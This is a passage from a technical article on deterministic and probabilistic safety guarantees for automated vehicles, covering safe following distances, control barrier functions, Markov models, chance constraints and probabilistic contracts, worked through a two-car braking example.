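The rear car may still be accelerating during the reaction time, so *h* can fall. At 20 m/s, *h* can fall by up to 15.4 m in that half-second, which is exactly its value when the gap is 40.4 m. The rear car must therefore respond when the gap reaches the safe distance, rather than when *h* reaches zero. It then brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

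Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the formula gives the shortest safe gap in the model. If the cars start any closer, some allowed behaviour ends in a collision. Their safety proof covers every controller that follows the rule, whether it drives gently or aggressively. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. A monitor derived from the model flagged the violation early enough for braking to prevent the crash.

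The equations leave out a good deal, including tyre friction. Strauss and Mitsch point out that with friction, the equations of motion would no longer have a simple exact solution and the proof would need more advanced methods. Designers may therefore accept a cruder model because they can prove properties of it.

### Barrier functions as filters

Control engineers call a quantity like *h* a barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a smooth system, and under a technical condition on *h*, the system cannot leave the region where *h* ≥ 0 if and only if *h* is not falling at any point on the region's edge, where *h* = 0.

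Some later methods required that *h* never fall anywhere in the region. A car 200 m behind another could then never close the gap. A control barrier function is less strict. At every state, at least one available command *u* must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(*h*)

where ḣ is the rate of change of *h*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the system approaches the edge, and is zero when it gets there.

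Engineers can use this condition to filter the commands of a controller they have not verified. If the controller outputs a command *u*₀, the filter replaces it with the command *u* that minimises ½(*u* − *u*₀)² among those that satisfy the condition. If *u*₀ already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

For the rear car, take α(*h*) = *h*, ignore the reaction delay and assume at every moment that the front car is braking at 8 m/s². The condition then becomes *u* ≤ 4(*h*/*v*ᵣ − 1), where *u* is the rear car's acceleration. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the controller requests an acceleration of 1 m/s².

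| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 55 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A designer can make the filter intervene later by choosing a steeper α. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the car could hold its speed until the gap was 35 m.

Finding a suitable function takes some skill. For example, "the gap minus 5 m" is unsuitable because its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds. This does not include the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) states the general rule that the command must affect the function's first rate of change, and refers to more elaborate versions for cases where it does not. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier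 and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes finding a usable function and respecting the limits on commands as the main challenges in deploying such filters.

Those limits matter most once the system has left the safe region. Ames and colleagues note that if noise or a modelling error pushes it out, a controller that satisfies the condition will bring it back. In the example, a gap of 20 m at these speeds gives *h* = −5 m, and the filter requires braking of at least 5 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² the designers promised. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this kind of conflict. For systems with linear equations, they calculate the states in which some command satisfies both the safety condition and the actuators' limits.

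Small, continuing disturbances can also widen the region the system stays in. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system stays within a relaxed version of the original region. Suppose the relaxed region for the rear car were *h* ≥ −2 m. The designers could then add 2 m to the gap, if they knew how large the disturbances could be.

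### Who chooses the numbers

Everything so far depends on the figure of 8 m/s² for the front car. IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other road users, is meant to settle which assumptions of this kind a safety model must include. About 30 organisations, including Waymo, Ford, Uber and Nvidia, worked on it, according to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

The working group listed the quantities that need a limit in each of a set of common driving situations. For a car following another, it listed only the front vehicle's braking. For a car between two others, the IEEE overview adds the maximum reaction time and acceleration of the vehicle behind, and its minimum braking. A model that ignored these could make the car brake so hard to avoid the vehicle ahead that the one behind hit it. A 2025 amendment covers lane changes and more types of road user, according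 to IEEE SA, the institute's standards body.

The standard names the quantities but does not set their values. In IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, the working group's chair, Jack Weast, said that regulators should choose them, as they choose speed limits. Weast was also a vice-president at Mobileye, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had made the same argument in 2017. The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit restricts what drivers may do, whereas an official maximum braking figure of 8 m/s² would not stop the front driver from braking at 9 m/s². The figure would settle whether the rear car's designers had been reasonable, which matters in court, but their assumption could still be false.

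Annex 1 of Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2022), the federal justice ministry, sets numerical requirements for responding to vehicles that cut in. The automated car must react within 0.1 s and brake at 6 m/s², or at 2.4 m/s² if it is designed to carry standing or unbelted passengers. For following another vehicle, the annex requires an appropriate distance under the ordinary traffic rules. It does not contain the limit of 10 m/s² for vehicles ahead that IEEE attributed to a German regulation in 2022.

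If a third car cuts in 5 m ahead of the rear car while travelling 20 km/h slower, the two would collide in 0.9 s. At that speed difference, the annex requires a car with belted passengers to avoid a collision if at least 0.71 s remain, so the rear car would have to avoid it. At a difference of 40 km/h, the threshold would be 1.18 s and only 0.45 s would remain, so the annex would require the rear car only to reduce the severity of the crash. Manufacturers may depart from these numbers if they justify and document their reasons.

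If no regulator has set a value, the designers have to choose one and justify it. The companion guidance from IEEE (2024) includes ways to update that value as a situation develops.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a mathematical formula, with anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of learned numbers. In a reachability proof, a program starts from a set of inputs and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a set that is certain to contain every possible output. Suppose one unit of the network computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*), and *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. Then 2*x* − *y* lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the program passes that range to the next layer.

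Simple versions of this calculation track only ranges, so their results are often too wide. If two units both output *x*, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. The program may therefore fail to prove a true statement. Any statement it does prove holds for every input in the set, including inputs nobody has tested.

If a small network set the rear car's acceleration from the gap and the two speeds, its designers could try to prove that it always brakes at 4 m/s² or more when the gap is below 25 m and both speeds are between 19 and 21 m/s. That proof would cover infinitely many combinations of gap and speeds, but none in which either car is travelling at 22 m/s.

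Correct perception from camera images is much harder to specify. The designers might want to prove that the network's distance estimate is between 29 and 31 m whenever a car is 30 m ahead. The input set would then be all the images the camera could record of a car at that distance. No formula separates those images from the rest, because it would have to account for every model of car, every kind of light and every smear on the lens. Engineers can, however, easily define the set of images in which each pixel differs only slightly from the same pixel in a given photograph. A proof for that set covers faint noise in one picture, but not the same car in fog, which changes most of the pixels a great deal.

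Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, not pixels. They suggest that perception networks should produce an explicit description of the scene, with its uncertainty, so that engineers can verify the software that uses the description. This division is sensible, particularly since they report severe problems of scale and specification in verifying very large networks directly. However, a proof about that software still depends on an assumption about perception. If the distance estimate is accurate to 1 m, the rear car is safe when it measures a gap of 41.4 m, but engineers need another kind of evidence to establish the 1 m accuracy.

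### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex arrangement lets designers use a complex controller without proving anything about how it works. The complex controller drives the car most of the time while a monitor tracks the car's state. The monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the car leaves the region in which that controller could keep it safe. Unlike a control barrier function, which adjusts individual commands, a Simplex monitor replaces the controller altogether. Zheng and colleagues use a Simplex layer as the runtime part of their proposed design.

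In the rear car, a learned planner might choose the speed while the monitor compares the gap with the RSS distance ten times a second. When the gap becomes too short, the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again. The planner can be wrong in any way, as long as the car does not accelerate at more than 2 m/s² before the brakes take effect. A trusted component must enforce that limit.

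The half-second in the formula has to include the wait for the next check, the reaction and the time the brakes take to build up force. With 0.1 s between checks and the German annex's figures of 0.1 s for the reaction and 0.3 s for the brakes to reach 6 m/s², these delays add up to the full half-second.

The proof also assumes that the monitor receives the correct gap and speeds. If the monitor shares a camera with the planner and the camera misses the front car, the monitor will not intervene, and the backup will fail along with the planner, as on Ariane 5. The switch and brakes must also work, and the front car must brake at no more than 8 m/s². Finally, braking must be a safe response, which depends on how close any vehicle behind is and how quickly it reacts.

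### The case for worst-case proofs

A person or a program can check a deterministic proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it. Designers can also combine such proofs. Under RSS, a car works out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this would no longer work under a reasonable-looking extra rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind. The car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, so designers would have to analyse all the vehicles together.

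The proof needs no driving data, although choosing the 8 m/s² figure sensibly does. Mobileye proposed RSS partly for this reason, since a purely statistical safety case would require an enormous number of test miles, and the count would restart after each change to the planning software. An RSS proof still holds after such a change if the new software follows the rule.

Ledinot (2021), who works at the aerospace and defence company Thales, argues in *CPS Engineering* that safety in cyber-physical systems mainly means keeping control under disturbances, and that interactions overlooked in the specification are now as much of a concern as broken components. Ledinot recommends designs based on sets and invariants, combined with adversarial testing and probability estimates.

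### Bounds that are too loose, too tight or impossible

Critics object that safe bounds can make a system useless. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 65.4 m at 20 m/s, which would also be enough if the front car hit a stationary lorry. With cars 5 m long, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590, and the loss grows with speed. Weast told Fierce Sensors that perfect safety would mean driving at 5 mph (8 km/h) or slower, or not at all. Filters can also keep a system from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filtered system can settle in the wrong place or circle endlessly.

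Designers can often improve the system instead of relaxing the assumption about others. If the rear car's guaranteed braking rose from 4 to 6 m/s², its safe gap would fall from 40.4 m to 22.0 m, a far larger change than any plausible adjustment to the front car's limit would produce. Designers can also use different values for dry and icy roads, provided the car can detect which it is on.

A bound that is too tight is false for some drivers, and the proof then gives no protection in the cases where it matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than the limit, the inductive proof breaks "and there might be an accident". Under RSS the rear car would not be to blame, but this does not protect its passengers. Designers can, however, use the same equations to calculate how bad the failure would be. The guarantee is lost as soon as braking exceeds the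 limit, but the physical danger increases gradually. With a gap of 40.4 m, front braking of 9 m/s² leads at worst to an impact at 4.7 m/s, and 12 m/s² to one at about 8.2 m/s.

Unbounded noise is the most difficult case because there is no largest error for a proof to cover. Engineers often model sensor error with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size. If the standard deviation is 1 m and the sensor takes 20 independent readings a second, an error of more than 5 m will occur about once in 24 hours of driving. Real sensors have physical limits on their error, but these are too large to be useful in a proof. A radar with a range of 250 m cannot be wrong by more than 250 m, but a car that had to allow for an error of that size could not drive at all. It is more practical to prove that the car is safe for errors up to 5 m and to estimate how often larger ones occur. The guarantee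 for a whole journey is then probabilistic.

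## Probabilistic guarantees of safety

To calculate how likely unbounded sensor noise is to cause an accident, engineers need a model in which some steps are random. The simplest is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future.

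### Two missed frames

Suppose the rear car has a camera that takes ten frames a second, and its detector misses the front car in any one frame with probability 0.01. After one miss, the software uses the front car's last position as an estimate. After two misses in a row, it loses track of the front car and, in this simplified example, the rear car hits it. The Markov chain has three states: "seen", "missed once" and "crash". From either of the first two, a miss (probability 0.01) moves the chain to the next state in that list, and a detection (probability 0.99) takes it to "seen".

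The probability of a crash in one pair of frames is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Ten frames contain nine overlapping pairs, and the chain gives a crash probability of about 0.0009.

Both figures assume that misses are independent. In fog, whatever hid the car in one frame will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later. If half of all misses are followed by another, the probability for one pair is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, fifty times the probability for independent misses. For ten frames, it rises to about 0.044.

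Independence is therefore a separate safety assumption, and designers can easily overlook it because it appears in the model only as the same number used twice. Counting misses does not test it, because a detector that misses 100 frames in 10,000 has a miss rate of 0.01 whether the misses are scattered or come in runs. Engineers have to look at what happens after each miss, and can then give the "missed once" state its own probability. Even that may not be enough, because the chain keeps no record of the fog once the detector detects the car again. A more faithful model would have separate states for fog and clear air, which would double the number of states to check.

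### Open choices and the worst probability

A Markov chain needs a probability for every event, including when the front driver brakes. A Markov decision process can leave some steps as choices with no assigned probabilities. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once the scheduler is fixed, only the random steps remain, so a crash has a single probability. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines the guaranteed probability of safety as the lowest value over all schedulers, which is 1 minus the highest probability of a crash.

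For example, suppose two misses in a row cause a crash only if the front car brakes in the second of those frames. Its driver brakes once, at any moment. A model checker, a program that examines every behaviour of a model, can find the worst moment by working backwards from the last frame:

1. With one frame left, braking just after a miss causes a crash with probability 0.01, because the detector has to miss once more. Braking just after a detection causes none.
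2. With two frames left and the car just seen, braking now is harmless. If the driver waits, the detector misses the next frame with probability 0.01, and braking then causes a crash with probability 0.01. The worst choice is to wait, which gives 0.0001.
3. The program repeats this comparison for three frames, four frames and so on, and keeps the higher value each time.

| Frames left | Worst crash probability, car just seen | Worst crash probability, car just missed |
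|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.01 |

A driver who decides in advance when to brake causes a crash with probability at most 0.0001. The worst scheduler brakes only after the camera in the car behind has a miss, which makes a crash over ten seconds 63 times more likely, with probability 0.0063. This upper bound is valid but pessimistic, because no real driver knows what that camera has missed. Designers could restrict the scheduler to what a driver can see, but this would make the calculation much harder.

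For open choices that the system's own controller makes, engineers look for the best scheduler. In *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lesser calculates the highest probability that a system stays inside a safe set of states for a given number of steps, and the controller that achieves it. In one example, automated anaesthesia, the controller adjusts the infusion of propofol to keep the drug's concentration in three compartments of the body within safe limits, while an anaesthetist gives extra doses at moments the controller cannot predict.

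### Writing the requirement in logic

Engineers usually state the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson laid the groundwork in *A Framework for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1989), and their logic became known as PCTL, for probabilistic computation tree logic. In PCTL, a limit on the risk over 100 frames looks like this:

P≤0.001 [ F≤100 crash ]

F means "at some point in the future", here within 100 steps, so the formula is true if the probability of a crash in that time is at most 0.001. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) adapted this kind of logic to models with open choices, where the limit must hold under every scheduler. The rear car meets the limit if the front driver fixes the moment in advance, but under the worst scheduler the probability of a crash is 0.0063, which is above the limit.

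Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker developed PRISM, the best-known model checker for such formulas. Cleaveland and colleagues also name the tool Storm. Both programs solve equations that cover every path through the model instead of simulating journeys, so their results account for sequences of events too rare to turn up in a million simulated runs.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

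Probabilities such as a detector's miss rate are never known exactly, so an interval Markov decision process replaces each one with a range. The model checker then searches for the worst combination of scheduler and probability values within those ranges.

If the misses are independent and the miss rate is between 0.01 and 0.03, the probability of a crash in one pair of frames is between 0.0001 and 0.0009, so a threefold uncertainty in the miss rate becomes a ninefold uncertainty in the crash probability. Over ten frames, the probability is between about 0.0009 and 0.0079, and a designer who wants to claim that the car is safe has to use the upper figure.

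This wider range still does not cover fog, where a second miss has a probability of 0.5. The designers could give the "missed once" state a separate range of 0.01 to 0.5. The worst-case probability of missing both frames in a pair then becomes 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. That is almost 17 times the earlier upper figure, but it no longer depends on the misses being independent.

The definition Cleaveland and colleagues use requires each probability range to start above zero or be exactly zero, so the designers must decide beforehand which steps are impossible. If they give zero probability to a false detection, in which the camera reports a car that isn't there, the model checker will leave out that possibility.

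An interval model is conservative if the real detector's probabilities fall within the ranges in every state, because the calculated probability of safety is then no higher than the real one. Limited data can make a range wrong, and so, less obviously, can grouping different distances into one state. For example, if one state covers all gaps from 30 to 40 m, the detector may miss a car at 40 m twice as often as one at 30 m. The average miss rate for the state would then be too low for a rear car that stays near 40 m. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how the miss rate varies within each state and widen the range to allow for it. They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability.

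### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires an inequality to hold with at least a given probability. It suits continuously varying quantities such as sensor error. If the form of the noise is known, engineers can often turn the constraint into a fixed margin.

In the worst-case calculation, the rear car needed a gap of 40.4 m at 20 m/s. Suppose its sensor error has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m, and the true gap must be at least 40.4 m with probability *p*. If the error follows a normal distribution, the margin for *p* = 0.999 is 3.09 standard deviations. If the designers know only the standard deviation, they need the much larger margin given by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution.

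| Required probability | Measured gap needed, normal error | Measured gap needed, any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42.7 m | 50.3 m |
| 0.999 | 43.5 m | 72.0 m |
| 0.999999 | 45.2 m | 1,040 m |

If measurement noise is normally distributed, guaranteeing safety with high probability requires very little extra distance between vehicles. The extra distance is small almost entirely because a normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, and these are the hardest errors to observe. A radar that occasionally measures the distance to a bridge instead of a car does not have normally distributed errors.

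A probability of safety can apply to each moment separately or to all moments together. "At every moment, the gap is long enough with probability 0.999" is a weaker requirement than "with probability 0.999, the gap is long enough at every moment". If the weaker requirement holds at each of 100 moments, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 0.001, if all the failures happen together, or as high as 0.1, if no two happen together. Chance constraints usually express the weaker requirement, but PCTL can express the stronger one.

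### Barrier functions with a probability

The deterministic proof used a barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. With random disturbances, engineers can use a function *B* that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of *B* rises by at most *c* in one step, then

probability of reaching an unsafe state within *N* steps ≤ *B*(start) + *cN*

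If the process stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, *B* is at least 1 in every run that has failed and at least 0 in the others. The average of *B* over all runs is therefore at least the fraction that have failed. This average starts at *B*(start) and grows by at most *c* per step.

If frames are missed independently, let *B* be 0 when the detector has just seen the car, 0.01 after one miss and 1 after a crash. From "seen", the expected value of *B* after the next frame is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. From "missed once", it is 0.01, so it does not rise. This gives *c* = 0.0001 and a bound of 0.001 for ten frames, slightly above the 0.0009 from the chain.

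With three states, the exact calculation is just as easy. A barrier function is more useful when gaps and speeds vary continuously and no program could list every state, because the engineers only have to prove the condition on *B*. But the bound grows with time, and after 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes, it reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything. A deterministic barrier function guarantees safety for any length of time, as long as its assumptions hold.

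### Contracts that contain probabilities

Carmakers buy many subsystems from suppliers and often discover integration errors only during assembly. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) aims to let manufacturers analyse reliability before that stage. Its contracts divide a component's inputs into random ones, which follow a specified probability distribution, and open ones, which may behave in any way the assumption allows. A component meets the contract at level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the guarantee holds whatever the open inputs do. For example, a carmaker could specify how often the camera will face glare and ask a supplier for a detector that is accurate to 1 m in 99.9% of runs, however the front car moves.

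If one component meets its contract at level β₁ and another at β₂, together they meet the combined contract at level β₁ × β₂. Levels of 0.999 for the detector and 0.9999 for the brakes give 0.9989. The rule requires that the two components share no random inputs and that neither component's output is a random input to the other. The combined contract also treats the two sets of random inputs as independent.

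When every component has to work, assuming that components fail independently has little effect on the result. Even if the detector and brakes fail for related reasons, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.001 + 0.0001, so both work with probability at least 0.9989. Assuming independence gives 0.9989001. The assumption makes a large difference when the designers rely on one component to work after another has failed.

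Delahaye and Caillaud also considered measuring the share of time in which a component behaves correctly, but rejected it because the shares for individual components do not determine the share for the whole system. If the detector and the brakes each work 90% of the time, both may work at once anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* instead puts probabilities inside the contract, whose assumption and guarantee can both contain chance constraints, such as "at every step for the next five seconds, the distance error is below 1 m with probability at least 0.999". A component either meets the contract or does not, so components combine under the ordinary rules for contracts, without multiplying probabilities of satisfaction. One contract can replace another if its assumption is no stronger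 and its guarantee is no weaker.

This framework covers systems with linear equations and random noise. Its algorithms convert the contracts into optimisation problems that standard software can solve, and use conservative approximations where a chance constraint has no exact formula. Designers can also use the framework to generate a controller that meets a contract. One demonstration applies it to electric power distribution in an aircraft. The probabilities apply to each moment separately, so a designer who needs a limit on the risk of a whole journey still has to add them up.

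*Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2024) uses assumptions without probabilities. An assumption describes a set of permitted input histories, including their timing, and the contract sets a limit on the probability of the guarantee. *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* (Hampus and Nyberg) requires that limit to hold for every permitted history, so a supplier does not need to know how likely each one is.

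Their example is a main power source with a backup. The main source must last at least 6 hours with probability at least 0.7. If it lasts at least 3 hours, long enough to charge the backup, the backup must supply 2 more hours with probability at least 0.8. The whole system should supply power for 7 hours with probability above 0.45, and it does, because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The multiplication doesn't assume independence, since the backup's 0.8 applies whenever the main source fails after the third hour.

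Hampus and Nyberg's algorithm checks such a design by searching for probabilities that satisfy both components' contracts but violate the system's. If there are none, the design is correct. If it finds some, it returns "unknown" rather than "false", because it requires the backup's 0.8 only on average over the permitted histories. In the worst case this allows, every backup failure happens after the main source has lasted 6 hours, so the system's probability is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The algorithm can therefore confirm the target of 0.45, but it would return "unknown" for a target of 0.55, even though the design meets it.

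Neither version of the algorithm allows circular dependence between components. The backup depends on the main source but not the other way round. In the rear car, however, the detector affects the braking, the braking changes the gap, and the gap affects the detector's next input. Engineers would have to break this loop, for example by treating each frame as a separate step.

More recent work broadens the theory. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg) describes general rules for contracts with or without probabilities and illustrates its proof system on automatic emergency braking. *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) also addresses probabilistic contracts.

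### What designers gain from a stated risk

A deterministic guarantee does not estimate the risk that remains if its assumptions fail. Hampus and Nyberg point out that many industrial safety specifications limit the probability of an undesired event within a certain time. One of their examples is a limit of 0.05 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours. Designers need probabilistic reasoning to show that a system meets such a limit.

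Designers can also use a stated risk to choose between improvements. Halving the detector's miss rate to 0.005 would cut the probability of two misses in a row to a quarter if misses are independent, but only to a half in fog, from 0.005 to 0.0025. Reducing repeated misses in fog from one in two to one in ten instead, for example by adding a radar, would cut the probability in fog to 0.001. Designers could not compare these two options using fixed bounds.

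Probabilistic methods also handle unbounded noise. Lesser argues that worst-case planning gives overly conservative results for random systems. This criticism is fair for sensor noise, because extreme values are rare and engineers can measure how often smaller ones occur. It is weaker for rare events that have no recorded data, such as a new kind of roadworks.

### Doubtful numbers, large models and shared causes

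Critics of these methods question the source of the probabilities. A model checker can calculate a crash probability to six decimal places even when the miss rate it uses is a guess. Lesser represents the anaesthetist's decisions as a Markov chain and admits that this oversimplifies how people decide. Using a range for an uncertain probability partly addresses the problem, because the analysis then shows how much the result depends on it.

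In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address distribution shift, which can make a range estimated on one set of roads wrong on another. They first calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds for every system within the ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the system there still falls within them. A manufacturer that quoted only the first figure would mislead its customers. If the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.001 and the ranges fit the new roads with probability 0.95, the overall crash probability could be as high as about 0.051, because nothing limits it in the remaining 5% of cases.

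The size of the model is a more practical obstacle. If the designers divide gaps of up to 200 m into steps of 1 m, and both cars' speeds of up to 40 m/s into steps of 0.5 m/s, the model has 1.28 million states. A third car with its own gap and speed multiplies that by 16,000, to about 20 billion. Lesser acknowledges that exact calculation scales poorly, but has applied it to planning a path among 50 moving obstacles, and has used approximations for a six-dimensional spacecraft rendezvous problem. Peper and colleagues point to contracts, smaller equivalent models and sampling as ways to reduce the work. Coarser steps also reduce the number of states, but the designers then have to widen the ranges to keep the model conservative, which weakens the guarantee.

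The most serious objection is that failures assumed to be independent may not be, which can make a dangerous system look fifty or more times safer than it is. A main component and its backup may fail for the same reason, as with several Waymo cars facing the same cones. A camera and a radar that each miss the car with probability 0.01 would both miss it with probability 0.0001 if the failures were independent, but the probability could be as high as 0.01, in which case the radar adds nothing. Delahaye and Caillaud's rule against shared random inputs catches only some of these cases. The camera's contract might list "glare" as a random input and the radar's might list "spray", and the rule would accept the pair even though the same wet road causes both.

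Designers can include a known common cause in the model, for example by using separate states for fog and clear air. For causes they have not thought of, they can use ranges wide enough to allow for dependence, or conditional guarantees like the backup power source's 0.8. Either option makes the claim weaker or harder to establish. For the camera and radar, the supplier would have to show how often the radar misses a car that the camera has missed. A detector that misses one frame in 100 produces few such cases to study.

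## What is lost in moving between the two kinds of guarantee

A car's designers can prove that its braking rule is safe behind any car that brakes at 8 m/s² or less, but they can only estimate how often its camera fails to detect the car ahead. To make one claim about the whole vehicle, they have to turn a probability into a bound or a bound into a probability. Either conversion can lose information or require a new assumption.

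### Cutting off the tail

Engineers usually turn a distribution into a bound by choosing a limit and proving the system safe for every value within it. Suppose traffic records show that front cars brake harder than 8 m/s² in 1 braking in 10,000. A proof that assumes braking no harder than 8 m/s² then covers any single braking with probability 0.9999, but the rear car will meet many thousands of brakings and may well meet one that the proof doesn't cover.

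If the brakings are independent, the chance that *n* of them all stay within the limit is 0.9999ⁿ. If they are not, the designers can still use the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once.

| Brakings | Chance of a breach if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
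| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

The actual chance of any breach can be far below the union bound. If all the breaches come from the one car in 10,000 with racing tyres, a rear car that follows a single car for 1,000 brakings has a 0.01% chance of any breach, but if it is following such a car, every braking is a breach.

A breach voids the proof but doesn't necessarily cause a crash. As long as the other assumptions hold, a crash can happen only when the front car exceeds the limit, so the probability of a crash is at most the probability of a breach. For 1,000 brakings, the designers could claim a crash risk of no more than 10%, which nobody would accept. The true risk is probably much lower, because a crash also requires the rear car to be close to its minimum gap and the front car to keep braking hard. If only 1 breach in 200 met those conditions, the risk would be at most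 0.05%. But the designers would need evidence for the 1 in 200, and the bound of 8 m/s² provides none, because it doesn't indicate whether the brakings above it reached 8.1 or 12 m/s².

They could instead raise the limit, for example to 10 m/s², which would increase the safe gap at 20 m/s from 40.4 m to 45.4 m. But to claim at most 1 crash in 10 million journeys of 50 brakings each from the breach probability alone, they would need a limit that front cars exceed at most once in 500 million brakings. Records of ten million brakings could not show that a limit is exceeded so rarely, so the choice would depend on a guess about the shape of the tail of the distribution of braking rates. In a design study for a small cargo drone, Ledinot uses average-case probabilities for mission reliability, but worst cases and extreme-value statistics, the study of rare large values, for safety.

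### When the conversion is exact

The conversion loses nothing for a single statement about a normally distributed quantity, such as the rear car's sensor error. One example in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* is the statement that a variable is at most 1 with probability at least 0.7. This is true exactly when the variable's mean plus 0.52 standard deviations is at most 1, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.52 about 70% of the time. The contract in the example requires the statement to be false, so the sum must be above 1.

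Where no such formula exists, the same paper uses two approximations, one stricter than the original statement and one looser. A design that can satisfy the stricter version can also satisfy the original, and a design that cannot satisfy the looser version cannot satisfy the original. If a design can satisfy only the looser version, the approximations do not determine whether it can satisfy the original.

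Designers also lose precision when they convert several quantities to fixed bounds separately. Suppose the rear car's distance reading and its prediction of the front car's movement each have a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each error stays below 3.1 m with probability 0.999, so a designer who converts both and adds the bounds needs a margin of 6.2 m. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.4 m, and a margin of 4.4 m gives the same probability. The extra 1.8 m covers combinations of errors that almost never occur. However, if one cause drives both errors, so that they are always equal, the full 6.2 m is necessary. The smaller margin is therefore justified only if designers have evidence that the errors are independent.

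### When a random input becomes an open choice

A probability can also disappear when engineers connect two components, because Delahaye and Caillaud do not allow a supplier to treat an input as random if another component controls it. For example, a camera supplier might assume a distribution of gaps to the car ahead, but in the finished car the braking system controls the gap.

Their solution is to make the input an open choice and add a small intermediate component, a wrapper. It passes on either the random value or the value from the other component, depending on an open switch. The camera's contract must then hold for every gap its assumption allows.

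Suppose the camera always fails beyond 150 m but never at shorter distances, and the gap exceeds 150 m in 0.1% of the runs in the supplier's data. If the gap is treated as random, with the frequencies in that data, the camera meets its contract at level 0.999. If the gap is allowed to take any value, it could exceed 150 m in every run, so the level falls to zero. The supplier can recover a useful guarantee by assuming that the gap is at most 150 m, but someone must then show that the car uses the camera only within that range.

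### Getting a probability from a bound

The opposite conversion needs information the bound does not contain. "The front car never brakes at more than 8 m/s²" is true on a road where everyone brakes gently and on one where everyone brakes at exactly 8 m/s². A rear car that keeps the full safe gap of 40.4 m is safe on both roads.

Suppose the rear car follows at 35 m, and the designers want to know the risk if the front car brakes to a halt. The safe-distance formula shows that, with worst-case reaction and braking by the rear car, the cars collide if the front car brakes harder than about 6.6 m/s². The bound does not determine how often the front car brakes that hard, so the probability of a collision could be anything from 0 to 1.

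If a designer assumes that all values within the bound are equally likely, the result depends on which quantity they treat as uniform. If the front car's braking rate is uniform between 2 and 8 m/s², the car stops too quickly (above 6.6 m/s²) in about 24% of stops. The same range corresponds to stopping distances between 25 m and 100 m. If those are uniform instead, the car stops too quickly in about 7% of stops. Neither assumption follows from the bound, and the first gives more than three times the risk of the second.

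A deterministic proof does support one probabilistic statement. Because the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does, the guarantee is at least as probable as the assumption. If front cars stay within the limit in 99.99% of brakings, and the other assumptions hold, the rear car is safe in at least 99.99% of them. The 99.99% figure is a new premise that the designers have to support with data.

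### "If A then G" and "G given A"

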